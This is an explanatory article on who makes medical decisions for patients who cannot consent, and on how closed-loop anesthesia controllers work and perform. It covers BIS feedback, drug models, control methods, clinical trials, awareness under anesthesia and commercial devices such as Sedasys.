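# AI decision authority over people who are unconscious or unable to consent

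## Who decides for a person who cannot consent, and what could a machine decide?

Decision authority over people who cannot consent is the power to decide what medical care they receive while they are unconscious, confused or otherwise unable to decide for themselves. Doctors, relatives and courts have long held this power, and machines now have a small part of it. Automatic devices adjust anesthetic drugs, ventilators and blood pressure in people who cannot speak, and researchers have proposed artificial intelligence (AI) models that would estimate what an unconscious patient would have chosen. Whether machines should decide more depends heavily on which decisions they would take over, and medicine already has rules for which people make which decisions.

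### One patient, three states

An invented but ordinary case shows how the rules work. A woman of 68 goes into hospital for an operation on a bowel tumor. The surgeon and the anesthesiologist explain the operation and its risks, and she asks a few questions and signs the consent form. An hour later she is unconscious, and the anesthesiologist controls her drugs, breathing and blood pressure. The operation goes well, but that night her heart stops. The staff restart it. Four days later she is still in a coma, on a ventilator in intensive care, and a doctor asks her husband what she would want.

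Before the operation, the patient has the authority to decide, and she uses it by giving informed consent. Many clinicians think of informed consent as a four-part checklist, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*: the patient has the capacity to decide, the doctors disclose the relevant facts, and the patient understands them and chooses freely.

Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at the time it must be made. It has four commonly accepted elements: understanding the facts, appreciating that they apply to oneself, reasoning about them, and expressing a choice. Some patients with locked-in syndrome, who can think but cannot move or speak, lack only the last. Chaet (2019) contrasts capacity, a clinical standard for one decision at one time, with competence, a legal standard for all decisions at all times. The distinction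 is less clear in practice because clinicians' findings often carry legal weight and many judges consider only the decision before them.

The woman loses capacity once the anesthetic takes effect, but nobody asks her husband to decide for her because she consented to the operation an hour earlier. Her consent set the operation's purpose and rough limits, and the surgeon and anesthesiologist make their choices within those limits.

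The cardiac arrest falls outside them, and there is no time to ask anyone, so the emergency exception applies. *Advance Directives* (2022), part of the American Medical Association's Code of Medical Ethics, says physicians should give urgently needed treatment when the patient cannot take part in the decision and neither a directive nor a proxy is available. They may withdraw the treatment later, once they learn what the patient wanted. The exception lets the staff treat the woman while they find out her wishes, but it gives them no standing power to decide how she should live or die. By the fourth day it no longer applies, because her husband is there and can act as her proxy.

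### The usual order

Two questions now need answers: who speaks for her, and by what standard. The speaker is a proxy, which many sources call a surrogate. The AMA Code of Medical Ethics puts first the person whom the patient named, and after that a relative or other close associate, as local law allows. The standard comes from a sequence that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes as the orthodox view. With the patient's own voice placed at the top, it runs as follows:

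1. If the patient has capacity, she decides. Her present wishes always outrank anything she wrote earlier.
2. If she lacks capacity, her advance directive guides the decision. This is a set of instructions about future treatment, or the naming of a proxy, that she made while she had capacity. Someone still has to check that her present condition is one the document covers.
3. Without a usable directive, the proxy applies substituted judgment, which means deciding as the patient would have decided. The evidence includes her past choices, her views on how life should be lived, and her attitudes to sickness, suffering and particular procedures.
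4. When nobody knows enough about her to do that, or when she never had capacity, the proxy decides by her best interests: the pain a treatment would cause, the likely benefit, any lasting impairment, and her quality of life as she herself experiences it.

A proxy's power has limits. Under the AMA code, the physician should consult an ethics committee or a similar body if the husband's choice is clearly not one she would have made, could not reasonably count as good for her, or mainly serves somebody else. The same applies when no proxy exists or relatives cannot agree.

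Practice also departs from this sequence. *Court-appointed medical guardian study reveals role in care*, from the University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy & Innovation, reports that Michigan and some other US states have no law that automatically makes a relative the proxy. A hospital there may therefore have to ask a court for a guardian. Kornicki (2026), a critic of the system, writes in *The Hospital Pipeline* that of 211 older patients who received guardians this way at the university's hospital, nearly half got a professional who was a stranger to them. Prisoners can fare worse. *Surrogate Decision-Making in Carceral Healthcare* cites research at one large academic hospital where correctional officials took part in decisions for about half of the incarcerated patients and were the primary proxy in about a third of those cases.

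### How often someone else decides

Hospital patients often need someone else to help make decisions for them. A study led by Alexia Torke of the Indiana University School of Medicine, summarized by Mad in America (2014), found that almost half of hospital patients aged 65 and over needed this help with at least one decision within 48 hours of arriving. Only a quarter of them had documents to guide it. *The Challenges in Using eHealth Decision Resources for Surrogate Decision-Making* cites a figure of up to 71% for the share of intensive care decisions in the first 48 hours that involve a surrogate. David Wendler, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, told the medical journalist Kusterbeck that he estimated the share at more than 75% for end-of-life decisions.

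These decisions often determine whether the patient lives. *Prevalence of long-term decision regret and associated risk factors* followed 748 pairs of intensive care patients and their proxies, most of them the patient's spouse or child. A third of the patients died in the unit, and 92% of those deaths came after a decision to limit life support. Since 85% of all the patients had arrived with orders to attempt everything, including resuscitation, many of those decisions must have been made during the stay.

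The woman in the example probably left nothing in writing, though the odds are close to even. In *Experiences with estate planning and discussing end-of-life preferences*, Lin and Horowitz (2025) surveyed 8,750 US adults and found that 31% had a living will or other advance directive. The share was 44% among people in their 60s and 64% among those in their 70s. In an earlier review of 150 US studies, reported by Medical Xpress (2017), 29.3% of people had living wills, so the overall rate seems to have changed little.

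Estimates for named proxies vary more. The same review found that 33.4% of people had appointed one, and 36% of the 1,002 registered voters in Compassion & Choices' *National Voter Study* (2023) had done so in writing. Wendler's estimate is about 20%. The two counts are better evidence than one expert's round number, although Compassion & Choices is an advocacy group and polled only voters. Even by the higher figures, most American adults have not named a proxy.

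The share of people with an advance directive differs widely by country and by group. In South Korea, 11.1% of older adults had one in the survey reported in *Determinants of advance-directive completion for end-of-life preparedness among older Korean adults*. More than a third of Germans had one in a population survey cited in *To bill or not to bill*. Within the United States, several studies in *Advance directives prior to COVID-19 diagnosis* found that the rate among White people was nearly twice that among Black or Hispanic people. Any system that relies on written wishes will therefore have less information about some patients than about others.

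A signed directive may also never reach the doctors treating the patient. Among the voters who had a directive, only 30% had shared it with a doctor, and 21% had shared it with neither a doctor nor their proxy. The German documents were six years old on average, and only about a quarter of the people who wrote them had consulted a lawyer or physician. Software that searches the hospital's records would probably miss most directives like these, and it should not treat an empty file as a sign that the patient had no wishes.

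### Dose, treatment and goal

A machine could be given very different amounts of authority in this arrangement. *Dose authority* is the power to adjust treatment toward a target that a human has set. During the woman's operation, a pump might deliver an anesthetic and hold her Bispectral Index (BIS) near 50. The BIS is a number from 0 to 100, computed from brain waves, that indirectly measures how deep the anesthesia is. The pump repeatedly measures the BIS, compares it with the target and corrects the dose, a process engineers call closed-loop control.

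*Treatment authority* is the power to choose a treatment or its target, such as which drug to give, whether to aim for a BIS of 50 or 40, or whether to place a breathing tube through the mouth or through a surgical opening in the neck. *Goal authority* is the power to decide what the treatment is for. When a patient is on a ventilator in intensive care, someone must decide whether it is there to give her brain time to recover, to keep her comfortable until her children arrive, or whether it no longer serves any purpose she would accept. Humans divide these powers differently as the patient's condition changes.

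| Stage | Dose | Treatment | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before surgery | Not yet in use | Doctors propose, she agrees | She decides |
| Under anesthesia | Anesthesiologist, or a device holding the anesthesiologist's target | Surgeon and anesthesiologist, within her consent | She decided beforehand |
| Cardiac arrest | Emergency staff | Emergency staff | Staff assume survival until they learn more |
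| Coma | Nurses, doctors and devices | Doctors propose, her husband agrees | Her husband, guided by her known wishes |

A device can go from maintaining a target to choosing one without anyone intending it. Suppose the anesthetic pump also reads the patient's blood pressure, which drops as the drug goes in. Its engineers may have written a rule that lets the BIS rise from 50 to as high as 60 to keep the pressure from falling below some limit. While that rule is active, the device is choosing the target. A programmer who never met the patient has weighed lighter anesthesia against low blood pressure on her behalf, and unless the screen shows the change, the anesthesiologist may believe the target is still 50.

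A learning system that chooses treatments can also apply a decision about patients' goals that someone made during training. For example, a developer might train a model on past intensive care records to pick the blood pressure target that led to the best results. Someone has to define "best", and survival at 90 days is easy to count. A model trained on that measure will choose treatments as if survival at 90 days were what every patient wanted. An unconscious patient may have wanted something else, but a doctor who sees only the recommended target has no obvious way to correct for that.

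Simple devices can have a similar effect over time. A ventilator that keeps a patient's oxygen steady for three weeks has only dose authority, but if the steady readings make her case look settled and nobody asks again what the ventilation is for, life support continues by default.

Advice can also shift a decision about goals. Wendler described to Kusterbeck how doctors might use a preference predictor, a model that estimates what an incapacitated patient would choose. The clinician would tell the proxy that the tool predicts the patient would refuse dialysis, and that the team plans to follow the prediction unless the proxy has reason to think otherwise. This is meant to relieve proxies, many of whom find the responsibility crushing, and a proxy who knows what the patient would want could still direct the treatment. But an unsure proxy would have to object to a plan instead of forming one,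 and if they said nothing, the prediction would in effect decide the treatment.

### A patient who cannot object

Most people who live with an automatic medical device help catch its errors. If an insulin pump delivers too much insulin, its wearer may feel shaky, eat something and disconnect it. A patient under general anesthesia cannot report pain, correct a mistake or switch off a device. She cannot withdraw her consent, so whatever she agreed to holds until she wakes. If the anesthesiologist has also given her a drug that blocks her muscles, she could not move even if she became aware. An error will be noticed only if a person or a sensor is monitoring for it, and a faulty sensor can both give the device wrong readings and hide the harm from the staff.

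Consent is less of a problem when unconsciousness is planned. Before surgery, a patient can ask whether a machine will control her drugs, refuse it, set limits and name her husband as proxy. She expects to be under for a few hours and can complain afterwards. A device that runs during those hours can therefore operate with her actual consent. If she is in a coma, its authority has to come from the emergency exception or from a proxy. She may have no set date for regaining the ability to review what it did, and if her incapacity is permanent, she never will.

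In *Ethically Sound Care Starts Before the ICU* (2026), the clinical ethicist Nneka Sederstrom argues that admission to intensive care is rarely planned and that families often do not know what the patient wants. Sederstrom recommends that staff discuss the goals of care within 12 hours of admission, but would prefer that families already know the patient's wishes when they arrive. Paperwork alone does not guarantee that they will. In *Preferences for end-of-life care in geriatric trauma surgery patients with immobilising fractures*, a small study of 51 people, 84.3% had a directive, a power of attorney or both, yet 74.5% said that others rarely or never asked about their end-of-life wishes.

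Many patients fall between full capacity and none. Torke described "a very large middle group" of older inpatients whose capacity comes and goes. Delirium, an acute confusion, is often reversible, while dementia usually gets worse. Pope (2023) points out in teaching material on directives that a patient may have capacity in the morning and lack it by the afternoon. Someone who cannot follow a complex treatment choice may still be able to appoint a proxy. Under the AMA code, physicians should involve such patients as far as possible, even when a proxy is in place. The present wishes of a person with dementia may also conflict with an earlier directive, and philosophers disagree about which should prevail.

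Suppose the woman is under light sedation and begins to wake from her coma, confused, and pulls at the breathing tube. She may be refusing the ventilator, she may be in pain, or the movement may mean nothing. A nurse can stop, speak to her and see whether she nods. An automatic sedation system that treats movement as a sign of too little drug would give her more, which would suppress the only objection she can make.

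## How does a machine keep a patient anesthetized, and how well does it do it?

A closed-loop anesthesia system usually controls only part of the anesthetic. General anesthesia combines unconsciousness, pain relief and lack of movement. Most systems hold the level of unconsciousness steady with propofol, a fast-acting drug that does not relieve pain. Many also control remifentanil, a short-acting opioid. The anesthesiologist normally gives the muscle relaxant separately, chooses the system's target and can take over at any time.

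### Once around the loop

Suppose a machine controls the propofol for the woman having the bowel operation, and the anesthesiologist has set a target BIS of 50. Sensors on her forehead pick up her brain waves, which generally become slower and larger as anesthesia deepens. A monitor converts them into the BIS, using a proprietary formula that its developers fitted to a database of behavioral assessments of sedated people. *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia* (Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues, 2014) advises treating the BIS as a probable indication of depth, not an absolute one.

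The controller, a program that can run on an ordinary computer, subtracts the target from the reading. A BIS of 60 means the patient is probably too lightly anesthetized, so the program speeds up the pump. The drug reaches her brain, her brain waves change, and the next reading shows the effect.

Surgery repeatedly disturbs this process. A dose that is enough before the first incision may be too small once the surgeon cuts. Facial muscle activity can raise the BIS, and electrical surgical tools interfere with the signal. The monitor that Moore and colleagues used therefore let the clinician choose whether to smooth its readings over 15 or 30 seconds. The longer window gives a steadier number but delays the controller's response.

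### From the pump to the brain

No pump can set the amount of propofol in the brain directly. Engineers predict it with a model that divides the body into connected compartments. Raymond, Moussa and colleagues (2025), in *MPC for tracking for anesthesia dynamics*, use four for each drug: blood, muscle, fat and an "effect site" that stands for the brain. The drug enters the blood, where its concentration Cp changes as follows:

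dCp/dt = u/V1 − (k10 + k12 + k13)·Cp + k12·C2 + k13·C3

Here u is the infusion rate, V1 is the volume of the blood compartment, and k10 is the rate at which the body removes the drug. The constants k12 and k13 describe the exchange with muscle and fat, whose concentrations are C2 and C3. Muscle responds about 10 times more slowly than blood, and fat about 100 times more slowly. Both absorb less propofol as they fill up, so an infusion rate that suits the first half hour of an operation can be too high by the third hour.

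A second equation describes the delay between blood and brain:

dCe/dt = ke0·(Cp − Ce)

The effect-site concentration Ce moves toward the blood concentration at a rate proportional to the gap between them. If the rate constant ke0 is 0.4 per minute, a plausible value for propofol, the gap halves in about 1.7 minutes. A controller that ignored this delay would keep adding drug while earlier doses were still taking effect.

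The last part of the model converts concentration into BIS:

BIS = E0 − Emax·Ce^γ / (Ce^γ + EC50^γ)

E0 is the BIS with no drug, and Emax is the largest fall the drug can cause. EC50 is the concentration that produces half that fall, so a patient with a high EC50 is more resistant to the drug. The exponent γ sets how steep the curve is.

An example with invented but realistic numbers shows why feedback is useful. If E0 and Emax are both 95 and γ is 2, the equation simplifies to BIS = 95·EC50² / (Ce² + EC50²), and a BIS of 50 requires Ce to be about 0.95 times EC50. For a patient with an EC50 of 3 micrograms per milliliter (µg/mL), Ce must be about 2.8 µg/mL.

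Suppose the woman's EC50 is 4.5 and nobody knows this. At 2.8 µg/mL her BIS is about 68, well above the usual surgical range of 40 to 60. She needs about 4.3 µg/mL. In a patient with an EC50 of 2, the same 2.8 µg/mL would lower BIS to about 31, well below that range.

Many hospitals outside the United States use target-controlled infusion, in which the pump adjusts its rate to reach a drug concentration that the anesthesiologist selects. The pump calculates the rate from a drug model and details such as the patient's age, weight, height and sex, but measures nothing in the patient. It could hold the woman at a calculated 2.8 µg/mL for the whole operation without correcting her BIS of 68. An anesthesiologist reading the monitor would raise the target, and a closed loop automates that correction. If the controller could raise her blood concentration to 4.3 µg/mL at once and hold it there, her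 BIS would fall to about 58 after 1.7 minutes and 54 after 3.5 minutes.

Correcting an overdose is harder than correcting an underdose because a controller can add propofol but cannot remove it, so it has to stop the pump and wait. When Moore and colleagues lowered the target BIS from 60 to 40 in healthy volunteers, the volunteers settled at the new level in about 5 minutes on average. When the target was raised from 40 to 60, even the three who reached 60 without being roused took about 8 minutes. A controller should therefore approach a deeper target cautiously.

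The model also becomes less accurate during the operation. According to *The future of target-controlled infusion and new pharmacokinetic models*, the way a patient's body distributes and breaks down a drug can change significantly over short periods. Even if the software had learned the woman's response perfectly in the first hour, it would still need to keep measuring it.

### Three ways to calculate the next dose

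The oldest common method is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. With e as the difference between the measured and target BIS, the infusion rate is:

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

The first term responds to the present error. On its own, it would often leave the woman short of her target, because the extra dose shrinks as the error shrinks. The second term adds up past errors and keeps raising the dose until the error is gone. The third responds to how fast the error is changing, so it slows the infusion when the BIS is already dropping quickly. Engineers choose the three constants in advance.

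PID control is simple and does not need an accurate model of the patient, but it handles delay poorly. The second term keeps growing while the drug is on its way to the brain, so the BIS can overshoot the target and then swing around it. Moore and colleagues cite two earlier studies in people where such swings occurred, and they argue that constants tuned for one patient at one depth of anesthesia will work poorly for another patient.

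In model predictive control, the program uses the drug equations to simulate many possible dose sequences over the next few minutes. It picks the sequence with the lowest total penalty for distance from the target and abrupt changes in dose, gives only the first dose, and repeats the calculation with the next reading. The program can also rule out any sequence that would exceed a maximum infusion rate, whereas a PID designer has to add such limits separately.

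The method depends on its model. Raymond and colleagues (2025) assumed that the controller had exact drug concentrations for every compartment, which no operating room can provide, and tested it on one simulated patient. *Incremental Model Predictive Control for Reference Tracking of Nonlinear Anesthesia Dynamics* (Raymond, Moussa and colleagues, 2026) describes a more realistic controller that estimates the concentrations. It also calculates changes in dose, so it does not need to work out the correct final dose from uncertain patient data. In 1,000 virtual patients, it settled closer to the target than a standard version did.

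Both papers raise the question of who chooses the mixture of drugs. Propofol and remifentanil both lower the BIS in this model, so many combinations produce the same reading. In the worked example, a patient with an EC50 of 3 could reach a BIS of 50 on about 2.8 µg/mL of propofol alone, or on 2.1 µg/mL with enough remifentanil to supply the rest of the effect. The BIS target does not determine which combination is better for the patient. Some systems fix a ratio between the drugs. The 2025 controller sets the balance itself, using a cost term in which clinicians can express their preferences, so whoever writes that term has some authority over treatment.

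In reinforcement learning, the third method, software learns a dosing rule by trial and error. Moore and colleagues trained theirs on a simulated patient, rewarding doses that brought the BIS close to the target. The program tried doses at every combination of error (the gap between the BIS and the target) and recent change in error, and produced a table of which dose to give in each case. The researchers froze the rule before using it on people, partly because an ethics board would more readily approve a system whose behavior did not change. With a resistant volunteer, the rule adapted only by giving more drug when the BIS was high.

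More recent learning systems control more drugs and use more data, but most have treated only simulated patients. MIT News reported in 2022 that one such program beat conventional software in simulations and closely matched what real anesthesiologists had done. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Anesthetics Collaborative Control*, trained two cooperating programs, one for propofol and one for remifentanil, in a simulator they built from records of real operations. *Multi-Agent Learning for Precise and Collaborative Control* (2026) reports a total dose about half of what human experts gave. That result needs testing in people before anyone relies on it. If the simulator used in that study also learned from ordinary operations, it had few examples of patients on half the normal dose, and its predictions would be least reliable at that dose.

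PID and rule-based controllers have anesthetized hundreds of surgical patients in trials. Tests of predictive control in people have been much smaller. *A comparison of propofol-to-BIS post-operative intensive care sedation* (Neckebroek, Ionescu and colleagues, 2018) describes a pilot study of it in intensive care patients after surgery, and Raymond and colleagues cite clinical tests from 2023. In Moore's study, reinforcement learning controlled propofol for 15 young, healthy volunteers who were not having surgery.

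A larger test of reinforcement learning has been registered. Clinical Trials Finder's *Reinforcement Learned Automatic Anesthesia System During Painless Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* describes a plan to enroll 164 fairly healthy adults at five Chinese hospitals and compare a trained model with anesthesiologists. The drug is ciprofol, a relative of propofol. CenterWatch's entry for the same trial (2025) listed it as recruiting in May 2025 and includes Shenzhen United Scheme Technology, which also employs three of Li's co-authors, among the trial's sponsors. The stated hypothesis is that professionals are "not inferior" to the AI model, which is the wrong way round, because showing this would not establish that the model was as good as the professionals.

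Some learning systems only give advice. *Clinical Evaluation of an AI-Assisted Decision Support System for General Anesthesia Management* (2026) compared one system's recommendations with what anesthesiologists did for 1,008 patients. The software and the doctors agreed on 73.3% of decisions. Agreement was 91.1% on adjusting the propofol dose but 68.6% on whether to raise or lower it. For several heart and blood pressure drugs, agreement was below 30%, and the software recommended treatment more often than the doctors gave it. Because nobody acted on the software's advice, the study cannot show which was right when they differed.

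### How to score a controller

Researchers start with the performance error, the gap between the measured and target BIS as a percentage of the target. If the target is 50 and the reading is 45, the error is −10%. Three measures summarize the errors in one patient:

- Median performance error shows bias. A negative value means that the patient was usually deeper than intended.
- Median absolute performance error ignores the sign and shows the typical size of the miss.
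- Wobble is the typical distance of the errors from their own median, so it shows how much the reading varied.

Two imaginary patients show why one measure is not enough. The first has readings of 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60 around a target of 50. The median error is zero, which looks perfect, but the median absolute error and the wobble are both 10%. The second patient stays at 45 throughout, so the median absolute error is also 10%, but the median error is −10% and the wobble is zero. An anesthesiologist could correct the second case by raising the target slightly, while the first needs a better controller.

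*Clinical Performance of a Bispectral Index Controlled Closed-Loop Administration System* (Schiavo, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2024) reports these measures for ACTIVA, a PID system tested in 139 people having plastic surgery. It compares the results with published figures for two earlier systems, Dual-Loop and iControl-RP. The table gives the median patient's result while the machine was maintaining anesthesia.

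| Measure | ACTIVA | Dual-Loop | iControl-RP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 139 | 83 | 75 |
| Time at 40 to 60 | 79.4% | 85% | 88.2% |
| Time below 40 | 16.2% | 12% | 7.6% |
| Median performance error | −10% | −6% | −3.3% |
| Median absolute performance error | 12% | 10.5% | 7.0% |
| Wobble | 8% | 8% | 6.1% |

Schiavo and colleagues write that ACTIVA "compares favorably" with the other two. Their figures support this only for speed. ACTIVA brought patients to the target range in 1.7 minutes, compared with more than 4 minutes for the others, but it used more propofol. During the operation, it did slightly worse on nearly every measure. The comparison is rough because the patients differed and iControl-RP used a different brain-wave index. All three systems tended to keep anesthesia too deep.

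### Machines against anesthesiologists

Closed-loop systems usually hold the BIS closer to its target than anesthesiologists do by hand. The main evidence is a 2026 meta-analysis by Felippe and colleagues, which combined 17 trials with 1,898 patients. Eichhorn (2026), in a summary of *Closed-loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia*, reports that automatic control increased the time within 10 points of the target by 17.6%. In a two-hour operation that comes to about 20 minutes, according to Medical Dialogues' *Would You Trust a Computer to Deliver Your Anesthesia?*

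Most of the improvement came from avoiding overly deep anesthesia. Time with a BIS below 40 fell by 17.2%, while time above 60 did not change. Patients were also ready to have their breathing tubes removed 1.7 minutes sooner. Total propofol use was about the same, so the machines seem to have timed the drug better.

Attention probably explains much of the difference. An anesthesiologist also has to manage blood loss and breathing and talk with the surgeon, and may not adjust an infusion that is already acceptable. A controller can make a small correction every few seconds for hours. Doctors may also deliberately keep patients more deeply anesthetized than necessary, because waking during surgery is a more obvious failure than waking slowly afterward.

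Some trials gave doctors the same information as the machine. Liu, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS*, randomized 180 patients at three Chinese hospitals to a commercial closed loop or to doctors who adjusted the same kind of infusion while reading the BIS. The closed loop performed better. Smaller studies have included children. *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children* describes a trial in 42 patients aged 7 to 14, in which the automated group spent more time with a BIS between 40 and 60, and another in 40 heart surgery patients, in which the two groups did about equally well.

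Felippe and colleagues' conclusion that automatic systems have a "superior safety profile" goes further than these results allow, because the trials mostly measured how well a machine controlled a number it was itself reading, rather than what happened to the patient. In an earlier review, *Performance of closed-loop systems for intravenous drug administration*, Spataru, Eiben and Pluddemann called the technology a research tool with uncertain risks and benefits. They rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low for most outcomes, according to the abstract that IVTeam republished.

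Joosten, Rinehart and colleagues looked for a benefit that patients might notice in *Anesthetic Management Using Multiple Closed-loop Systems and Delayed Neurocognitive Recovery* (2020). They randomized 90 surgical patients in Brussels, aged 60 or over, to manual care or to three automatic loops running at once. The first loop gave propofol and remifentanil to keep the BIS between 40 and 60. If the deviation was small, the loop treated it as a response to pain and changed only the remifentanil. If it was larger, the loop changed both drugs. The second loop gave fluids to improve the amount of blood the heart pumped with each beat, and the third adjusted the ventilator to keep exhaled carbon dioxide in range.

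Anesthesiologists sometimes had to override the software's dose limits. The software capped the propofol target at 3 µg/mL, which would have been too low for the resistant woman in the worked example unless remifentanil compensated. Of the 45 patients whose anesthesia was automated, anesthesiologists overrode the upper limit on propofol in 9 and the limit on remifentanil in 13.

A week after surgery, patients took a 30-point test of memory, attention and other mental abilities. The median score had fallen by one point in the manual group and had not changed in the automated group, a difference that just reached statistical significance (P = 0.033). The difference was still there after three months. More specific cognitive tests showed no difference at either time. When the researchers reanalyzed the main one-week result, adjusting for each patient's starting score, the difference shrank to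 0.7 points and was no longer significant (P = 0.14).

Even if the one-point difference is real, the trial cannot show that automation caused it. Three of the investigators, all experts in the system, cared for the patients in the automated group, while other anesthesiologists treated the manual group. Every patient in the automated group had a catheter in an artery for closer monitoring of the heart, which was optional in the manual group. Joosten and colleagues acknowledge that a change of this size would probably not affect daily life and that they cannot separate the effects of the three loops. Two of the researchers owned part of the company that developed the fluid software. The results justify a larger trial, but they do not establish that automated anesthesia protects the brain.

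### Does the target matter?

Keeping BIS closer to 50 helps patients only if 50 is better for them than other values. Observational studies had linked very deep anesthesia with later death and confusion. But frail patients may reach a low BIS on an ordinary dose, so their poor health, rather than the deep anesthesia, could explain these outcomes.

A large Chinese trial, *Bispectral Index-guided Anesthesia for Older Patients Having Noncardiac Surgery* (2025), randomized 6,982 people aged 65 or over. In one group, anesthesiologists aimed to keep the BIS between 40 and 60, while in the other they used their own judgment and could not see it. After a year, 10.2% of the guided patients and 10.0% of the others had died. Complication rates within 30 days were also nearly equal, at 10.4% and 10.6%.

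The two groups were at almost the same depth, averaging a BIS of 47 with guidance and 46 without it, so the trial does not show that depth is harmless. The anesthesiologists were already close to the recommended range, so there was little for them to correct using the monitor. The trial suggests that a closed loop aiming for 50 would not save many lives in hospitals like these, although some patients may have spent long periods too deep without this showing in the averages.

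The earlier Balanced Anaesthesia trial (Short et al., 2019) randomized 6,644 patients aged 60 or over who were having major surgery to lighter anesthesia, with a target BIS of 50, or deeper anesthesia, with a target of 35. The doctors could not always reach these targets, but the median readings were clearly different, at about 47 and 39. One-year mortality was 6.5% with lighter anesthesia and 7.2% with deeper anesthesia, a difference that was not statistically significant. The result is consistent with a modest effect in either direction, but it rules out the large effect that some of the observational studies had suggested.

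Anesthetic depth may affect confusion after surgery more than it affects survival. In a substudy of 515 patients from the Balanced trial, Evered and colleagues (2021) found delirium in 19% of the lighter group and 28% of the deeper group. But in a separate trial of 1,232 older patients, Wildes and colleagues (2019) found that using brain-wave monitoring to avoid very deep anesthesia did not reduce delirium, which occurred in 26% of patients with guidance and 23% without. On balance, the evidence gives anesthesiologists a reason to avoid unnecessary depth in older people, but it does not identify a single BIS target that a machine should use for everyone.

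### Aware with a low BIS

Holding the BIS at its target does not guarantee that the patient stays unconscious. Moore and colleagues saw one of the measure's weaknesses when they raised the target from 40 to 60 in eight volunteers. The controller correctly stopped the propofol to let the BIS rise, but in five volunteers the BIS stayed low, apparently because they had fallen into natural sleep. One had received no drug for ten minutes and still had a BIS near 40, although the drug model predicted a value close to full wakefulness. When a clinician spoke to the volunteer and shook their shoulder, the BIS rose sharply.

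This was only an inconvenience in the laboratory, but during an operation the same reading could leave a patient with almost no anesthetic just before an incision. A controller could guard against this by comparing the BIS with the drug model and alerting the anesthesiologist when the two differ widely.

Muscle relaxants can cause more serious errors in the monitor's readings. Schuller and colleagues (2015) gave them to ten volunteers without anesthetic. The volunteers were conscious but could not move, and their BIS fell, in some cases to the mid-40s. A reading of 45 would normally reassure an anesthesiologist, and a controller with a target of 50 would give less propofol.

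The isolated forearm technique is a more direct check of whether a patient is aware. Before giving the muscle relaxant, the anesthesiologist inflates a cuff around one arm to keep the drug from reaching the hand. Later, someone holds that hand and asks the patient to squeeze. A patient who squeezes in response has heard and understood the request, even though the rest of the body is still. A second request, such as to squeeze twice if in pain, can show whether the patient is suffering.

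Sanders and colleagues (2017) tried this on 260 patients shortly after doctors had placed the breathing tube, and 12 (4.6%) responded. Lennertz and colleagues (2023) repeated the test in 338 adults aged 18 to 40, and 37 (11%) responded. Hardly any patients in such studies remember the episode later. Moore and colleagues cite a rate of 0.13% for awareness during surgery, but researchers usually estimate that rate by interviewing patients afterwards, which would miss most of those who squeeze a hand.

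Researchers disagree about how much a response matters if the patient later forgets it. Some of these patients may be calm and barely conscious, and a squeeze just after the breathing tube goes in does not prove that they were aware during the operation. But 5 of the 12 in Sanders's study indicated they were in pain, and pain is bad while it lasts even if the patient forgets it. An automatic system that counts only remembered awareness as a failure would count those five cases as successes.

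This also limits what closed-loop trials can show. The meta-analysis found no increase in light anesthesia, but it defined light anesthesia as a BIS above 60. Joosten and colleagues reported no awareness, but with 45 people in the automated group and an awareness rate near 0.13%, they would have expected no cases.

Better brain measurements might help. *Anesthesia technology precisely controls unconsciousness in animal tests*, by Orenstein, describes a system from MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital that uses a brain rhythm between 20 and 30 cycles per second instead of the BIS. The researchers chose this rhythm because it tracked changes in brain cell firing as the animals lost consciousness. The controller held the rhythm close to the anesthesiologist's target through nine sessions, but the tests involved only two animals and used a signal recorded inside the brain. The team still has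 to find an equivalent signal that sensors on the human scalp can detect.

### Sedasys and end-tidal control

Sedasys was Johnson & Johnson's commercial attempt to automate propofol sedation for routine colonoscopies and examinations of the upper digestive tract in fairly healthy adults. It aimed for light to moderate sedation, in which a patient is drowsy but can still respond, and it did not use the BIS. A recorded voice in an earpiece told the patient to squeeze a handpiece, which also vibrated. The machine also monitored oxygen and breathing. Unlike a system that gives more drug when a patient moves, Sedasys automatically reduced or stopped the propofol when the patient stopped responding or breathed poorly. Only a clinician could raise the dose.

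In a trial of 1,000 patients, Pambianco and colleagues (2011) found that those sedated with Sedasys had fewer and milder drops in blood oxygen than those given the usual sedatives by the endoscopy team. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) nevertheless rejected the device in 2010, against the advice of its expert panel. The American Society of Anesthesiologists had opposed it. Patients vary widely in their response to propofol, and a patient who slipped into deep sedation would need someone present who could keep the airway open. The FDA approved Sedasys in 2013 on the condition that an anesthesia professional be immediately available.

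Johnson & Johnson withdrew Sedasys in 2016 because of poor sales. The approval restricted the device to light and moderate sedation, while many American endoscopists and patients were used to deep sedation with an anesthesiologist in the room. Keeping a professional on call also reduced the savings. No pattern of injuries forced the device off the market, so its failure reflects medical practice and money more than whether the controller worked.

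A different kind of automation reached American operating rooms after the FDA approved GE HealthCare's end-tidal control in 2022. Other countries had already used it for more than a decade. It works with anesthetic gases, whose concentration a monitor can measure in every breath. The "end-tidal" value is the concentration at the end of an exhalation, when the air comes from deep in the lungs and roughly reflects the amount of anesthetic in the blood.

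TopMedTalk's *ANESTHESIOLOGY® 2026*, an interview with the anesthesiologist Shahid Ali, explains how doctors use the machine. The clinician sets a target in units of MAC, adjusted for the patient's age. One MAC is the concentration at which half of patients do not move in response to an incision. The machine adjusts the anesthetic vapor and the flow of fresh gas to reach the target, and a "purge" function clears the gas quickly to wake the patient. The FDA has still not approved target-controlled infusion of propofol, in which the pump must calculate a concentration that it cannot measure.

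End-tidal control measures the amount of drug and not its effect on the brain, but measuring the effect may not prevent awareness any better. Avidan and colleagues (2011) randomized about 6,000 patients at high risk of awareness to monitoring by BIS, a brain monitor, or by end-tidal gas concentration. They found definite awareness in 7 patients in the BIS group and 2 in the gas group, so BIS showed no advantage. However, a machine set to one MAC holds the gas there for sensitive and resistant patients alike, and the anesthesiologist has to notice the difference and change the target. Ali also points out that the automation disengages when its settings become unsafe, after which the anesthesiologist has to control the gas by hand.

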